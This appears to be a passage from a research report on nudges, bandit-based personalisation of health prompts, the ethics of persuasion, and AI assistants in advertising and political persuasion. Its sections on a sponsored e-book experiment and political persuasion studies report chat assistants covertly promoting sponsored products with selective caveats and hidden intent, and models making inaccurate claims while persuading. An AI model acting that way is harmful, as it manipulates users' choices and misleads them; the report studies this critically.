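Sample size accounts for much of the gap. The typical published nudge had 484 people in its group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. The nudge units typically had about 10,000 people in each group and could detect effects below one point. If the true effect is one or two points, a trial of the smaller size will usually find nothing significant, and any significant result it does find will overstate the effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result had only about a one-in-ten chance of being published. Correcting for this reduced the published average from 8.7 points to 3.2, although the estimate is imprecise.

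The two sets of trials also tested different things. Academics used more face-to-face contact and changed the choice itself more often, while the nudge units mostly rewrote messages. DellaVigna and Linos also excluded defaults, which the units could rarely change. Their 1.4-point figure therefore indicates what a better letter can do, but is little guide to the effect of automatic enrolment. Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) also criticizes the 8.7-point average because it mixes unlike studies and includes some invalid tests.

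The median expert forecaster expected the nudge units' average effect to be 4 percentage points, while people who ran nudges for a living expected 1.95. The actual average of 1.4 points can still be worth having, because rewording a letter that has to go out anyway costs almost nothing.

### Which nudges work, and on whom

Defaults are the most dependable nudges, especially when a single decision is enough, as with joining a pension plan. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues see no reason to expect large effects from nudges in general, but they make an exception for defaults. Making an option easier to reach also seems to help. Better letters and well-timed reminders can change behaviour by about a percentage point at very low cost, while labels and other information do little on average. The evidence is weaker for behaviour that people must repeat daily, such as taking medicine or exercising. Hu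 and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.17 for health, too uncertain to rule out zero, and 0.45 for environmental choices, though the differences between areas were not statistically reliable.

The effects of nudges vary widely around the average. If publication bias is severe, 95% of nudges would have true effects between −0.92 and 1.08. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues compare this to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average but might add 108 minutes or take away 92, with no way to tell in advance which it will do.

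A company that wants to personalise nudges would like to know who gets the 108 minutes. Most of this spread, however, is between studies that tested different nudges on different behaviours in different places, so it doesn't show that people respond differently to the same nudge. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to compare people within one trial.

Even the 1.4-point average doesn't show how a letter affected different people. It could have persuaded 14 people in a thousand and had no effect on the rest, or persuaded 50 and put off 36 who would otherwise have acted. In the second case, an agent that knew which people were which could send the letter only to those it would persuade, and gain 50 people instead of 14. In the first case, choosing recipients would save postage but wouldn't persuade anyone else.

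Some evidence suggests that people differ predictably in how they respond to nudges. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 trials to look for systematic reasons why results vary, including how motivated people were to begin with. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) found that many kinds of nudges had more effect on people with lower incomes, less education, less knowledge of the subject or weaker skills with numbers. Nudges towards better options therefore narrowed the gap between them and everyone else. A nudge towards a worse option would presumably widen it, and a seller who could target the most responsive customers would often reach those least able to spot a bad deal.

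## How an agent selects, times and personalises nudges

An agent has to work out whom a letter would persuade before it can send the letter only to those people. It can't observe the letter's effect on a person directly, because nobody can both receive the letter and go without it. It has to infer the effect from how similar people responded and how the same person responded on other days.

### The selection loop

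Consider an app that tries to get people to walk more. Each day it repeats six steps:

1. It observes the person and the situation, such as yesterday's steps, the day of the week and the weather.
2. It estimates how far the person would walk after each nudge it could send.
3. It picks one of these nudges, or sends nothing.
4. It delivers the nudge.
5. It measures how far the person walks.
6. It uses the result to update its estimates.

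An agent can choose when to send a nudge by the same method it uses to choose which nudge to send. It treats a message about heart health at six in the morning and the same message at three in the afternoon as two different nudges.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to work out which is best while paying to play them. "Contextual" means that before each pull the gambler sees something that may affect which machine will pay. *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (Lei, 2017) treats the tailoring of health prompts as a contextual bandit problem. Earlier contextual bandit algorithms chose which advertisements and news articles to show on web pages.

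At each time *t*, the agent sees a context *x*, picks an action *a* from a menu *A*, and receives a reward *r*, which is a number recording how well things went. For every pair of context and action it keeps an estimate:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) = the reward it expects from action *a* in context *x*

The simplest way to update the estimate is to keep a running average. If the agent has now tried an action *n* times in a context, then:

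new *Q* = old *Q* + (*r* − old *Q*) / *n*

Suppose one of the first four people to get a message went for a walk, so the estimate is 0.25. The fifth person also goes for a walk, which counts as a reward of 1. The new estimate is 0.25 + 0.75/5 = 0.40, or two out of five.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest *Q* is exploiting what it has learned so far. But a good message can fail on its first few tries by bad luck, and the agent may then never send it again. The agent therefore also has to explore by sometimes trying actions that don't look best. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it picks a random action in a small share of cases, ε, and the action with the highest *Q* the rest of the time.

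*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a subtler rule called Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the action with the highest draw. An action with little data has a wide range, so the agent sometimes picks it. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the agent automatically explores less.

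### What matching can gain

Suppose half of an app's users respond to message A 30% of the time and to message B 10% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Sending either message to everyone gets a 20% response rate, so an ordinary trial of A against B would find no difference. An agent that can tell the two halves apart gets 30% by sending each half the message it responds to more often.

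In practice the agent would get somewhat less. If it sends a fifth of its messages at random to keep learning, those messages get 20% and the overall rate is 28%. If it also misjudges which half some users belong to, the overall rate falls further. Even with no random messages, an agent that misjudges a quarter of users gets 25%, and one that guesses each user's half gets 20%.

The gain from personalising also depends on the two halves responding best to different messages. If message A gets a 30% response from one half and 15% from the other, and message B gets 10% from both, the agent should send A to everybody. The halves differ in how strongly they respond to A, but it works better than B for both.

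It is surprisingly easy to build a contextual bandit that can't do any matching. In the formula that Song and colleagues give, the expected reward is the sum of one part that depends on the context and another that depends on the type of message:

expected reward = *β* · *x* + *γ*(*a*)

Here *β* is a list of weights for the context features, and *γ*(*a*) is the average advantage of message type *a*. A user's confidence today adds the same amount to the score of every message, so it can't change which message scores highest. The context may still help the model separate the effect of a message from the effect of a good day. But the formula needs another term that depends on *x* and *a* together to match messages to people. Without one, the agent in the example would score A and B equally for all users and stay at 20%.

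If A and B advertise running shoes, and *r* records dollars spent instead of steps walked, every formula above stays the same. The agent will then learn which message makes each customer spend more. The calculation doesn't include whether the customer needed shoes unless someone adds it.

Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal* distinguishes two ways to personalise a nudge. Personalising the delivery means choosing the kind of nudge that suits each person while keeping the same goal. If Sasha procrastinates and Rory cares what others think, a default may suit Sasha and a social norm may suit Rory. Personalising the choice means steering people towards different outcomes, such as nudging John to save 4% of his pay and Susan 8%, because 6% is too much for him and too little for her. A bandit can learn how to personalise delivery from people's responses alone, but it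 can personalise the choice only if someone defines success differently for John and Susan.

Some evidence supports matching the delivery to the person. The same article describes an experiment by Eyal Pe'er and colleagues, who gave people a questionnaire about how they make decisions and used the answers to pick a password nudge for each person. Matched nudges led to stronger passwords than unmatched ones. Such questionnaires are rarely available outside a study, which is one attraction of an agent that learns from behaviour instead.

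### The PEARL trial

Most trials of agents that personalise exercise prompts have been small, with 13 to 220 people. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger one. In 2024 Google enrolled 13,463 American users of its Fitbit activity trackers who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days.

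The control group received no nudges. Everyone else got one notification a day from the same bank of 155 messages, which covered six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise. The groups differed only in how the app selected the message and its time:

- In the random group, it selected both by chance.
- In the fixed group, it relied on a survey that people filled in at the start. Someone who reported trouble with planning got more messages about planning, and someone who preferred mornings got about 70% of their messages then.
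- In the reinforcement learning (RL) group, a contextual bandit made the selection and kept learning.

The bandit chose among 12 actions, each pairing one of the six themes with a send time of 6 am or 3 pm. It could not choose to send nothing. Its context included the user's age, survey answers, recent steps and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down they had given. The reward was the user's step count in the 24 hours after the nudge, compared with their usual count for the same hours on a weekday or at a weekend. Each night, a set of decision trees predicted the reward of all 12 actions for every user. The app chose the action with the highest predicted reward 80% of the time, or 70% when its models disagreed, and otherwise picked at random.

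| RL group compared with | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random nudges | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (p = 0.076) |
| Fixed, survey-based nudges | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (p = 0.098) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the bandit beat all three alternatives in the first month. In the second month, it still beat sending nothing, but its advantage over random and fixed nudges was no longer significant.

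The second month matters more because the researchers had chosen it in advance for their main test. They compared random nudges with none, fixed nudges with random ones, and the bandit with both fixed and random nudges. None of these four comparisons was significant. The gain of 210 steps over the control group was a secondary result. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in the version that the Journal of Medical Internet Research accepted in August, conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". The first month's results support this, but the second month's are inconclusive. The second month's estimates still favour the bandit, so its advantage may have faded or may just have become too small for the trial to detect.

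A gain of 296 steps is about 5% of the paper's baseline of 5,618 steps a day. (One of its tables gives a baseline of about 7,200 with a standard deviation of about 3,000, a combination that is impossible for people who all averaged under 8,000.) The control group received no messages and gained more than that, reaching 6,050 steps a day in the first month. People who join a study in a month when they have walked little tend to walk more afterwards, and enrolment ran from February into the spring. A before-and-after comparison of the bandit's users alone would have put its effect at more than twice the real figure.

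Neither random nor fixed nudges did detectably better than no messages in either month, although they came from the same bank of messages as the bandit's. Personal matching may explain the difference, but part of the bandit's gain may have come from learning what works better for nearly everyone. It sent about 10% more messages about people's ability to exercise than the random group received, and 7% more in the afternoon. A fifth group, in which everyone got the best common schedule, would have separated the two explanations.

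### Who dropped out of the analysis

The analysis included only 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled. (The paper gives 68%, which doesn't match its counts.) The researchers excluded people whose trackers showed too much walking at baseline. This exclusion is harmless because the nudges could not have affected baseline walking. They also required at least seven days with 500 steps or more in the baseline month and in each month of the study, to make sure people were wearing the tracker.

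That second rule is riskier, because nudges can affect whether people keep wearing a tracker. The analysis kept 59% of the bandit's group and 55% of the control group. People in the control group were also more likely to withdraw from the study, perhaps because they noticed that no messages came. If the nudges irritated some people into taking the tracker off, the analysis left out people the bandit had failed to help and overstates its effect. If the nudges kept some half-hearted walkers in the study, the analysis understates the effect. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison with random nudges, since both groups got a message every day.

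The exit survey is even weaker evidence. Among those who answered, 78% of the bandit's group and 74% of the random group said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, as did 49% of the control group, even though that group had received no nudges.

### Messages written for one person

Some of PEARL's messages assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby, and users without them complained. Better selection can only avoid such messages, while a language model can rewrite them.

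*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. For five weeks in the winter of 2024–25, each student received a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use. The text group opened the report through a link, the image group saw it as a picture in the chat, and the personalised group got the picture plus suggestions a language model had written for each student.

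To write each suggestion, the system drew on the student's profile, recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any comments on them. It searched a library the researchers had compiled from 3,219 public documents, generated further ideas, and selected those that looked most feasible and useful. It then set each suggestion in an everyday scene, such as the student's usual shower, and translated the likely saving into familiar terms.

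The personalised group cut its electricity use by 32.4% from the baseline, compared with 14.1% in the text group and 16.0% in the image group. The gap between the personalised and text groups was 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day (p = 0.014), and the gap with the image group was also significant. Hot-water savings were 14.1% in the personalised group, 11.5% in the image group and 4.3% in the text group, but even the gap between the personalised and text groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.087). Li and colleagues suggest that taking a shorter shower means giving up more comfort than switching off a light.

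The researchers excluded students with too many missing or invalid readings, which left 169 students for electricity and 166 for hot water. The students sent in the readings themselves. The electricity meters covered whole rooms, so roommates who weren't in the study affected the totals. The messages cost about $8 per student to generate and saved about $2 in utility bills, though model prices have been falling.

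A more basic limitation is that no group received equally detailed advice written for students in general. A usage report with tailored suggestions worked better for electricity than a report alone, but the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the tailoring rather than from getting practical advice at all. Much of that advice would also fail the Econ test for a nudge, because it gave students new information.

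*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a bandit and a language model each contribute. It analyses the exercise study for which Song and colleagues built their bandit. For four weeks, 54 people, mostly young and connected to a university, wrote a few lines each day about how they were doing and received a motivational message from one of five systems, picked at random each day. Fixed templates averaged 2.6 out of 5 for helpfulness when selected at random and 2.8 when selected by the bandit. Messages worded by a language model averaged 3.8 or 3.9, and it made no detectable difference whether the model or the bandit had selected the technique.

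These results are ratings of messages and don't measure exercise. The bandit also had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from in each version and, judging by its published formula, couldn't match techniques to people. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about bandits in general.

The interviews suggest that the wording mattered so much because people who had written a paragraph about their day expected the reply to take account of it, which the templates could not do. "I gave this whole message for like nothing," one participant said. Some told the app things they wouldn't have told their friends, including about anxiety and a death in the family, because it was only a computer. A language model can use such details to pick and word a message, whereas the bandit had only scores from a short questionnaire. The model's responsiveness may also encourage people to reveal more.

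When the language model also selected the technique, it stressed the benefits of exercise in 60–70% of its messages. People rated that technique highest, so favouring it may have been sensible. But without deliberate exploration, the model had little chance of discovering that a particular person responds better to competition. The bandit kept trying all four techniques, and people can inspect its rule for choosing between them. Song and colleagues recommend combining the two, with the bandit selecting the technique and the language model wording it. However, if every message is new, a good response may be due to the technique or to one well-chosen sentence, and the bandit attributes it entirely to the technique.

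### Hypernudges

Yeung (2016) coined the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises from data and keeps updating as the person responds. She contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle equally, including an ambulance on a call. Google Maps suggests a turn, and if the driver ignores it, the app works out a new route from the car's position and the latest traffic.

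In Yeung's account of the "hypernudge", data flow in three directions. A person's behaviour changes what that person sees next. Data about that behaviour also go to the choice architect, who can store them and reuse them for other purposes. Trends across the whole population then change what each individual sees. Yeung applies the term to systems that guide a decision but leave the person to make it, so it covers an agent that helps someone choose but not one that buys without asking.

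PEARL's bandit fits this description, but the fixed group's nudges do not, because their odds were set by the survey on the first day and never changed. It helps to think of a hypernudge as a changing arrangement of many nudges, since each notification from the bandit looked the same as one chosen at random.

PEARL gives reason to doubt Yeung's claim that hypernudging is "extraordinarily strong". Even with daily contact and continuous data from wrist-worn devices, the bandit increased people's walking by only about 5%. The same method may have a stronger effect on behaviour that takes less effort, such as clicking on an advertisement, but personalising a nudge and constantly updating it does not by itself make it powerful. Yeung's point about scale is more convincing, because a company can change what millions of people see at once, so even a small average effect changes a lot of behaviour.

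In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) argue more boldly that a phone could infer a person's biases from the sites they visit, how quickly they answer messages and the mood of what they type. With a stock of ready-made nudges and a learning algorithm, it could then predict "with a high degree of accuracy" which nudge would work. This is a position paper without an experiment, and no trial described in this report comes close to showing such accuracy. Their worry about consent is more convincing. A user may agree to reminders about saving, but the agent then adapts its tactics by itself, and the user may not know which tactics it has settled on or how to make it stop.

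### Can software take over the choice architect's job?

According to a 2022 paper in the journal AI & Society, software can select nudges, at least where the techniques are already known. A choice architect decides which option to steer people towards and which technique to use, and each decision is a selection from a set. Someone who sets a default, for instance, picks one option from a list. Given an objective, the best selection is the one most likely to achieve it. Software can make that prediction from more data than a person could read, and revise it in less time. Software that both selects the nudge and puts it in place is an autonomous choice architect.

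In this argument, inventing new nudges is deliberately left to people. PEARL fits that description well, since its bandit could only choose from existing messages. The dormitory system went a little further because its language model also wrote suggestions that weren't in any existing library, though the researchers had designed the message format. The distinction between selecting a nudge and inventing one is therefore less clear than it seemed in 2022.

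People still shape the nudges when an algorithm selects them. For example, a restaurant's app might use a learning algorithm to arrange the menu differently for each diner to maximise profit. The company may be unable to explain why one diner saw the steak first, but someone chose profit as the objective and allowed the algorithm to rearrange the menu and use diners' records.

The same holds for the trials. In PEARL, behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked those that a language model had added. The designers didn't include sending no message as an option, so the bandit could never learn to leave someone alone. Instead of listing every option, the researchers in Beijing told the model to make only low-risk suggestions, and one of them reviewed each suggestion before it was sent. Reviewing every suggestion by hand would be impractical for a company with millions of customers.

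People also decide which data the agent learns from. Women made up 86% of the PEARL sample, so an algorithm trained on it would have much less evidence about what gets men to walk. More data from the same kind of user would not help.

The goal is the hardest of these decisions to get right, because the agent will pursue whatever measure stands in for it. Song and colleagues rewarded their bandit for helpfulness ratings, so it learned which messages people like to read, whereas PEARL's bandit learned which messages people walk after. Even a well-intentioned measure can be wrong for some people. Behavioral Scientist describes research by Linda Thunström and colleagues on a nudge that made people spend less. It helped spendthrifts, but tightwads, who already spent too little for their own good, also cut back. An agent rewarded for saving people money would count both results as successes and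 keep nudging the tightwads, unless someone had given it the option of sending nothing and excluded their extra savings from the reward.

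## Persuasion, and how it differs from arranging a choice

A learning algorithm can identify a message that gets people to walk without identifying why it works. The message may give them a good reason to walk, or it may arrive just as they are putting their shoes on. Offering someone reasons one believes are good is rational persuasion, while picking the right moment is a nudge.

Persuasion gives a person reasons to consider, while arranging a choice changes how the options are presented. Suppose an assistant is promoting a history of Venice. It can tell a reader that the book covers the plague years, which she has asked about. She can check this, weigh it against the book's 700 pages, or reply that she doesn't want to read more about the plague. The assistant can also put the book first in the carousel. She can swipe past it, but its position gives her no claim to check or dispute.

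Discovering the influence also affects persuasion and choice arrangement differently. If the reader learns that the publisher paid for the recommendation, the plague chapters are still a reason to buy the book, although she may wonder what the assistant left out. But the book's first place in the carousel no longer gives her a reason to buy it once she knows that the position was for sale.

Hausman and Welch treat rational persuasion as the ideal way for a government to influence citizens, because they think nothing else fully respects people's control over their own choices. In a cafeteria, they would rather put up cards with nutritional information than rearrange the food. Lichtenberg (2016) replies in *For Your Own Good* that the food still has to go in some order even if the cards are up. Her objection also applies to speech. A speaker has to decide which facts to mention, in what order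 and how vividly, so almost any attempt at persuasion includes some choice architecture.

### Where reasons and arrangement mix

People can be steered with true information when someone else selects which facts they see. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages documentaries about others from the region who had escaped poverty by setting goals and working hard. Six months later, the researchers found small positive effects on saving and school enrolment. The films were factual, but the researchers could also have filmed people who worked hard and stayed poor. The films gave villagers good reason to conclude that escaping poverty is possible, but too little evidence to conclude that it is likely, because they showed only the successes.

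Lichtenberg's other example is Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Her lawyer, William Simon, went through the advantages of a plea deal, then the disadvantages, and ended by saying the deal "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse, but she took the deal after a more experienced colleague spoke to her. He covered the same considerations but put the disadvantages of a trial last, gave slightly more detail about the remote possibility of jail, and left out the remark about justice.

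Lichtenberg concludes that in the real world the distinction between informing and nudging "almost always breaks down". The story of Mrs. Jones doesn't quite support this, because more than the order changed. The level of detail, the closing remark and the speaker also changed, and Mrs. Jones may sensibly have given more weight to the more experienced lawyer. Even if every conversation contains both kinds of influence, it still makes sense to ask how much each contributes.

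Having to select facts doesn't excuse every selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door. An adviser who has to leave something out does much the same by omitting the one fact that would change the client's mind.

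A vivid warning, such as a grisly seatbelt video, can inform someone who has underestimated what a car crash does to people. Someone who already knows the figures learns little from it, but may find the risk harder to ignore the next time she gets into a car. The video is misleading if it makes the danger seem greater than it is.

Emotional appeals are harder to classify. Lichtenberg taught about the death penalty for years by setting out arguments and objections, and had little sense that she was changing anyone's mind. Then a visiting lawyer, Mike Millemann, told the story of a mentally ill client on death row, and students rushed up to ask how they could do the same work. They had learned something relevant about what a death sentence involves. But the client's crime had left a sheriff's deputy dead, and a story about the deputy's family would have been relevant too. Lichtenberg accepts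 that some emotions are appropriate to a situation, but she doubts that this settles much, because each side can find an appropriate story.

She also cites an experiment on donations to Save the Children. People gave more after seeing a picture of a girl named Rokia than after seeing statistics about hunger, and more after seeing the picture alone than after seeing it with the statistics. The statistics gave people no obvious reason to be less generous, so the picture probably influenced them partly by some means other than giving them reasons.

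With AI agents, the most common mixed case is a recommendation that someone accepts on trust. As Lichtenberg points out, almost nobody can judge pension plans or medicines without relying on experts. Such trust can be rational. A reader has good reason to take a librarian's advice if the librarian knows the books and gains nothing from the choice. If a publisher is secretly paying the librarian, that reason is false, and the reader can't allow for a payment she doesn't know about.

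### The book experiment

Advertising usually combines a good position with a sales pitch, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Salvi and colleagues varied the two separately. They ran their e-book experiment as two studies in January and February 2026, with about 400 American readers in each of five versions. The search version listed ten books to a page, with two sponsored books at the top. All four chat versions put a sponsored book first in a carousel of five. Each reader in the chat versions talked to one of five leading models of the time, three American (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and two Chinese (DeepSeek and Qwen).

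In every version, readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
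| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, persuasion with the intent hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Position alone had little effect. The result for the search page was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Neutral placement in the chat beat chance, but its result was not significantly higher than the search page's. Instructing the models to persuade, with the same layout, added 34 points, and the five models did not differ detectably.

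Order may still matter in other settings. A carousel of five books takes seconds to look through, and the software chose which books to sponsor at random, so it often put a book ahead of better matches for the request. A shop that sponsored only close matches might gain more from putting them first.

In the labelled version, readers saw a warning that the assistant would promote some products, and those products were marked "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than under unlabelled persuasion, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range for the true effect, from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but most readers who saw them still chose a sponsored book. The comparison is also less secure because it spans two studies.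 The labelled and hidden-intent versions were tested in the second, which began two weeks after the first ended.

To measure detection, the researchers asked readers whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each reader's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. Most low scores came from not noticing. When the persuasion was unlabelled, only 22.3% of readers reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many readers in the labelled version saw the labels but did not connect them to the assistant's advice, which would be a problem for rules that rely on disclosure.

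Readers then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuasion produced real conviction, because readers who had been talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the money.

That inference is weak. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most readers in every version preferred a dollar, so few can have been very attached to their choice. The test also compares the chosen book with a dollar, when it should compare it with the book the reader would otherwise have picked. Someone steered from an excellent novel to a decent one might still keep the decent one rather than take the dollar.

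Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Fewer than 40% had kept it to begin with, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds, though Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest. It was just as large among readers who had seen labels throughout.

The experiment covered a single session and one cheap type of product, and readers weren't spending their own money. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up online, which ordinary shoppers can do. Over many sessions, people might become warier of an assistant or come to trust it more. But a real advertiser would match books to readers instead of sponsoring them at random, and could plausibly do better than 61%.

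### How the assistants promoted the books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the assistants' descriptions into eleven tactics, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Three language models labelled the 1,207 persuasive conversations, and a tactic counted only when all three agreed.

When there were no labels and no instructions to hide their intent, the assistants used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books than for others. They were also more likely to link the sponsored book to the reader's tastes (65 points), to make impressive claims that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue (43 points) and to cite its popularity (33 points). Outright false praise was rare. The other books got more caveats (55 points) and more descriptions so flat that they read like a genre label (42 points). Assistants told to hide their intent toned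 most of this down, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank to 8 points.

Caveats about rival books were most strongly associated with success. In the researchers' statistical model, an assistant that hedged about every other book and never about the sponsored one was 21 points more likely to succeed than one that treated them alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for links to the reader's tastes. Praise had no detectable association, but it may still have helped, because the assistants praised almost every sponsored book and so left very few conversations without praise for comparison.

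These are all correlations, because the assistants chose their tactics in response to each reader. If the sponsored book suited a request and the other four did not, the assistant could honestly add caveats about those four, and the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. Researchers would have to randomly assign which assistants hedge to rule this out.

### Was it persuasion?

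A caveat such as "this one starts slowly" looks like rational persuasion, because the reader can weigh it and may like slow books. But if the sponsored book starts just as slowly and the assistant doesn't mention it, the true caveat creates a false comparison, and the reader can't weigh the fact that the assistant left out.

Flat descriptions are further from persuasion because they give no reason against a book. They make the book less noticeable, much as a low shelf does. In a conversation, the attention each option receives is part of the choice architecture, even though that architecture consists entirely of words.

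The random choice of which books were sponsored is a stronger reason to deny that the sales pitch as a whole was rational persuasion. It meant that the sponsored books were, on average, no better than the others and no better suited to the reader. The extra praise for them and the extra caveats about their rivals came from the sponsorship, so they contained no information about which book to choose. A reader who took the assistant's enthusiasm as evidence was mistaken, even though it is sensible to trust an impartial adviser.

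Like barristers, the assistants argued for whichever side they were given. But a jury knows that a barrister has a client, and it also hears from the other side. The labelled assistant came closer to meeting these conditions, although nobody argued for the other four books. The unlabelled one presented a sales pitch as advice, which many people would call manipulation.

### Large studies of political persuasion

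In politics, factual claims seem to move opinion more than psychological techniques do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

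The researchers assigned the models' strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to persuade. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

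Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Some models received the person's opening opinion and the reasons for it, while others also used details such as age, gender and party. This seems to conflict with the book experiment, where linking a book to the reader's tastes was among the best predictors of success. But the book result is only a correlation, and the arguments for and against a tax, unlike tastes in books, are much the same for everybody.

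More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed information. The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to invent facts increased its false claims but not its persuasiveness. Accuracy may instead have fallen because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

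In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer models shifted opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The models also raised more real money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the models' advantage in changing opinions. The models replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had trained against them.

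The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. It is therefore unclear how much of the persuasion was rational. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would count as rational persuasion if the claims were true. But Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments say.

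Five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The ranking deserves only moderate weight, because all eight results fell within 7.5 points of each other.

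The conversation affected signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. They didn't need to change their minds, so for them it may have worked more like a reminder than an argument.

All of these experiments used paid participants, and the researchers doubt that many people would have a long political conversation with a chatbot without being paid. A shopping assistant gets attention more easily because the customer starts the conversation.

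### Advertising in chat assistants

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, on its free tier and on Go, a cheap paid tier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a "last resort". *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) described a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. At that point OpenAI selected ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads, and it promised that advertisers would not see anyone's chats. By the end of August, OpenAI selected ads using the current conversation but not past chats or memories, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026).

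Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the ad system uses a language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, then runs auctions for the ad space. This system is separate from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies. A practical reason for the separation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), is that a fault in the ad system then doesn't delay the answer.

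On this account, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the book experiment's neutral placement than to its persuasive assistant, because the model that writes the answer isn't promoting anything. An ad for meal kits under a recipe is still well timed, but the largest effect in the experiment came from mixing promotion into the advice, which the separate systems are meant to prevent. Users have to trust OpenAI on this, since they can't inspect the instructions behind a reply.

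Other companies are also experimenting. Salvi and colleagues mention Meta, and Google, which put ads in its AI search summaries in 2024.

OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and that ads help pay for the free tier. By late October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a new format that shows product pictures while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image.

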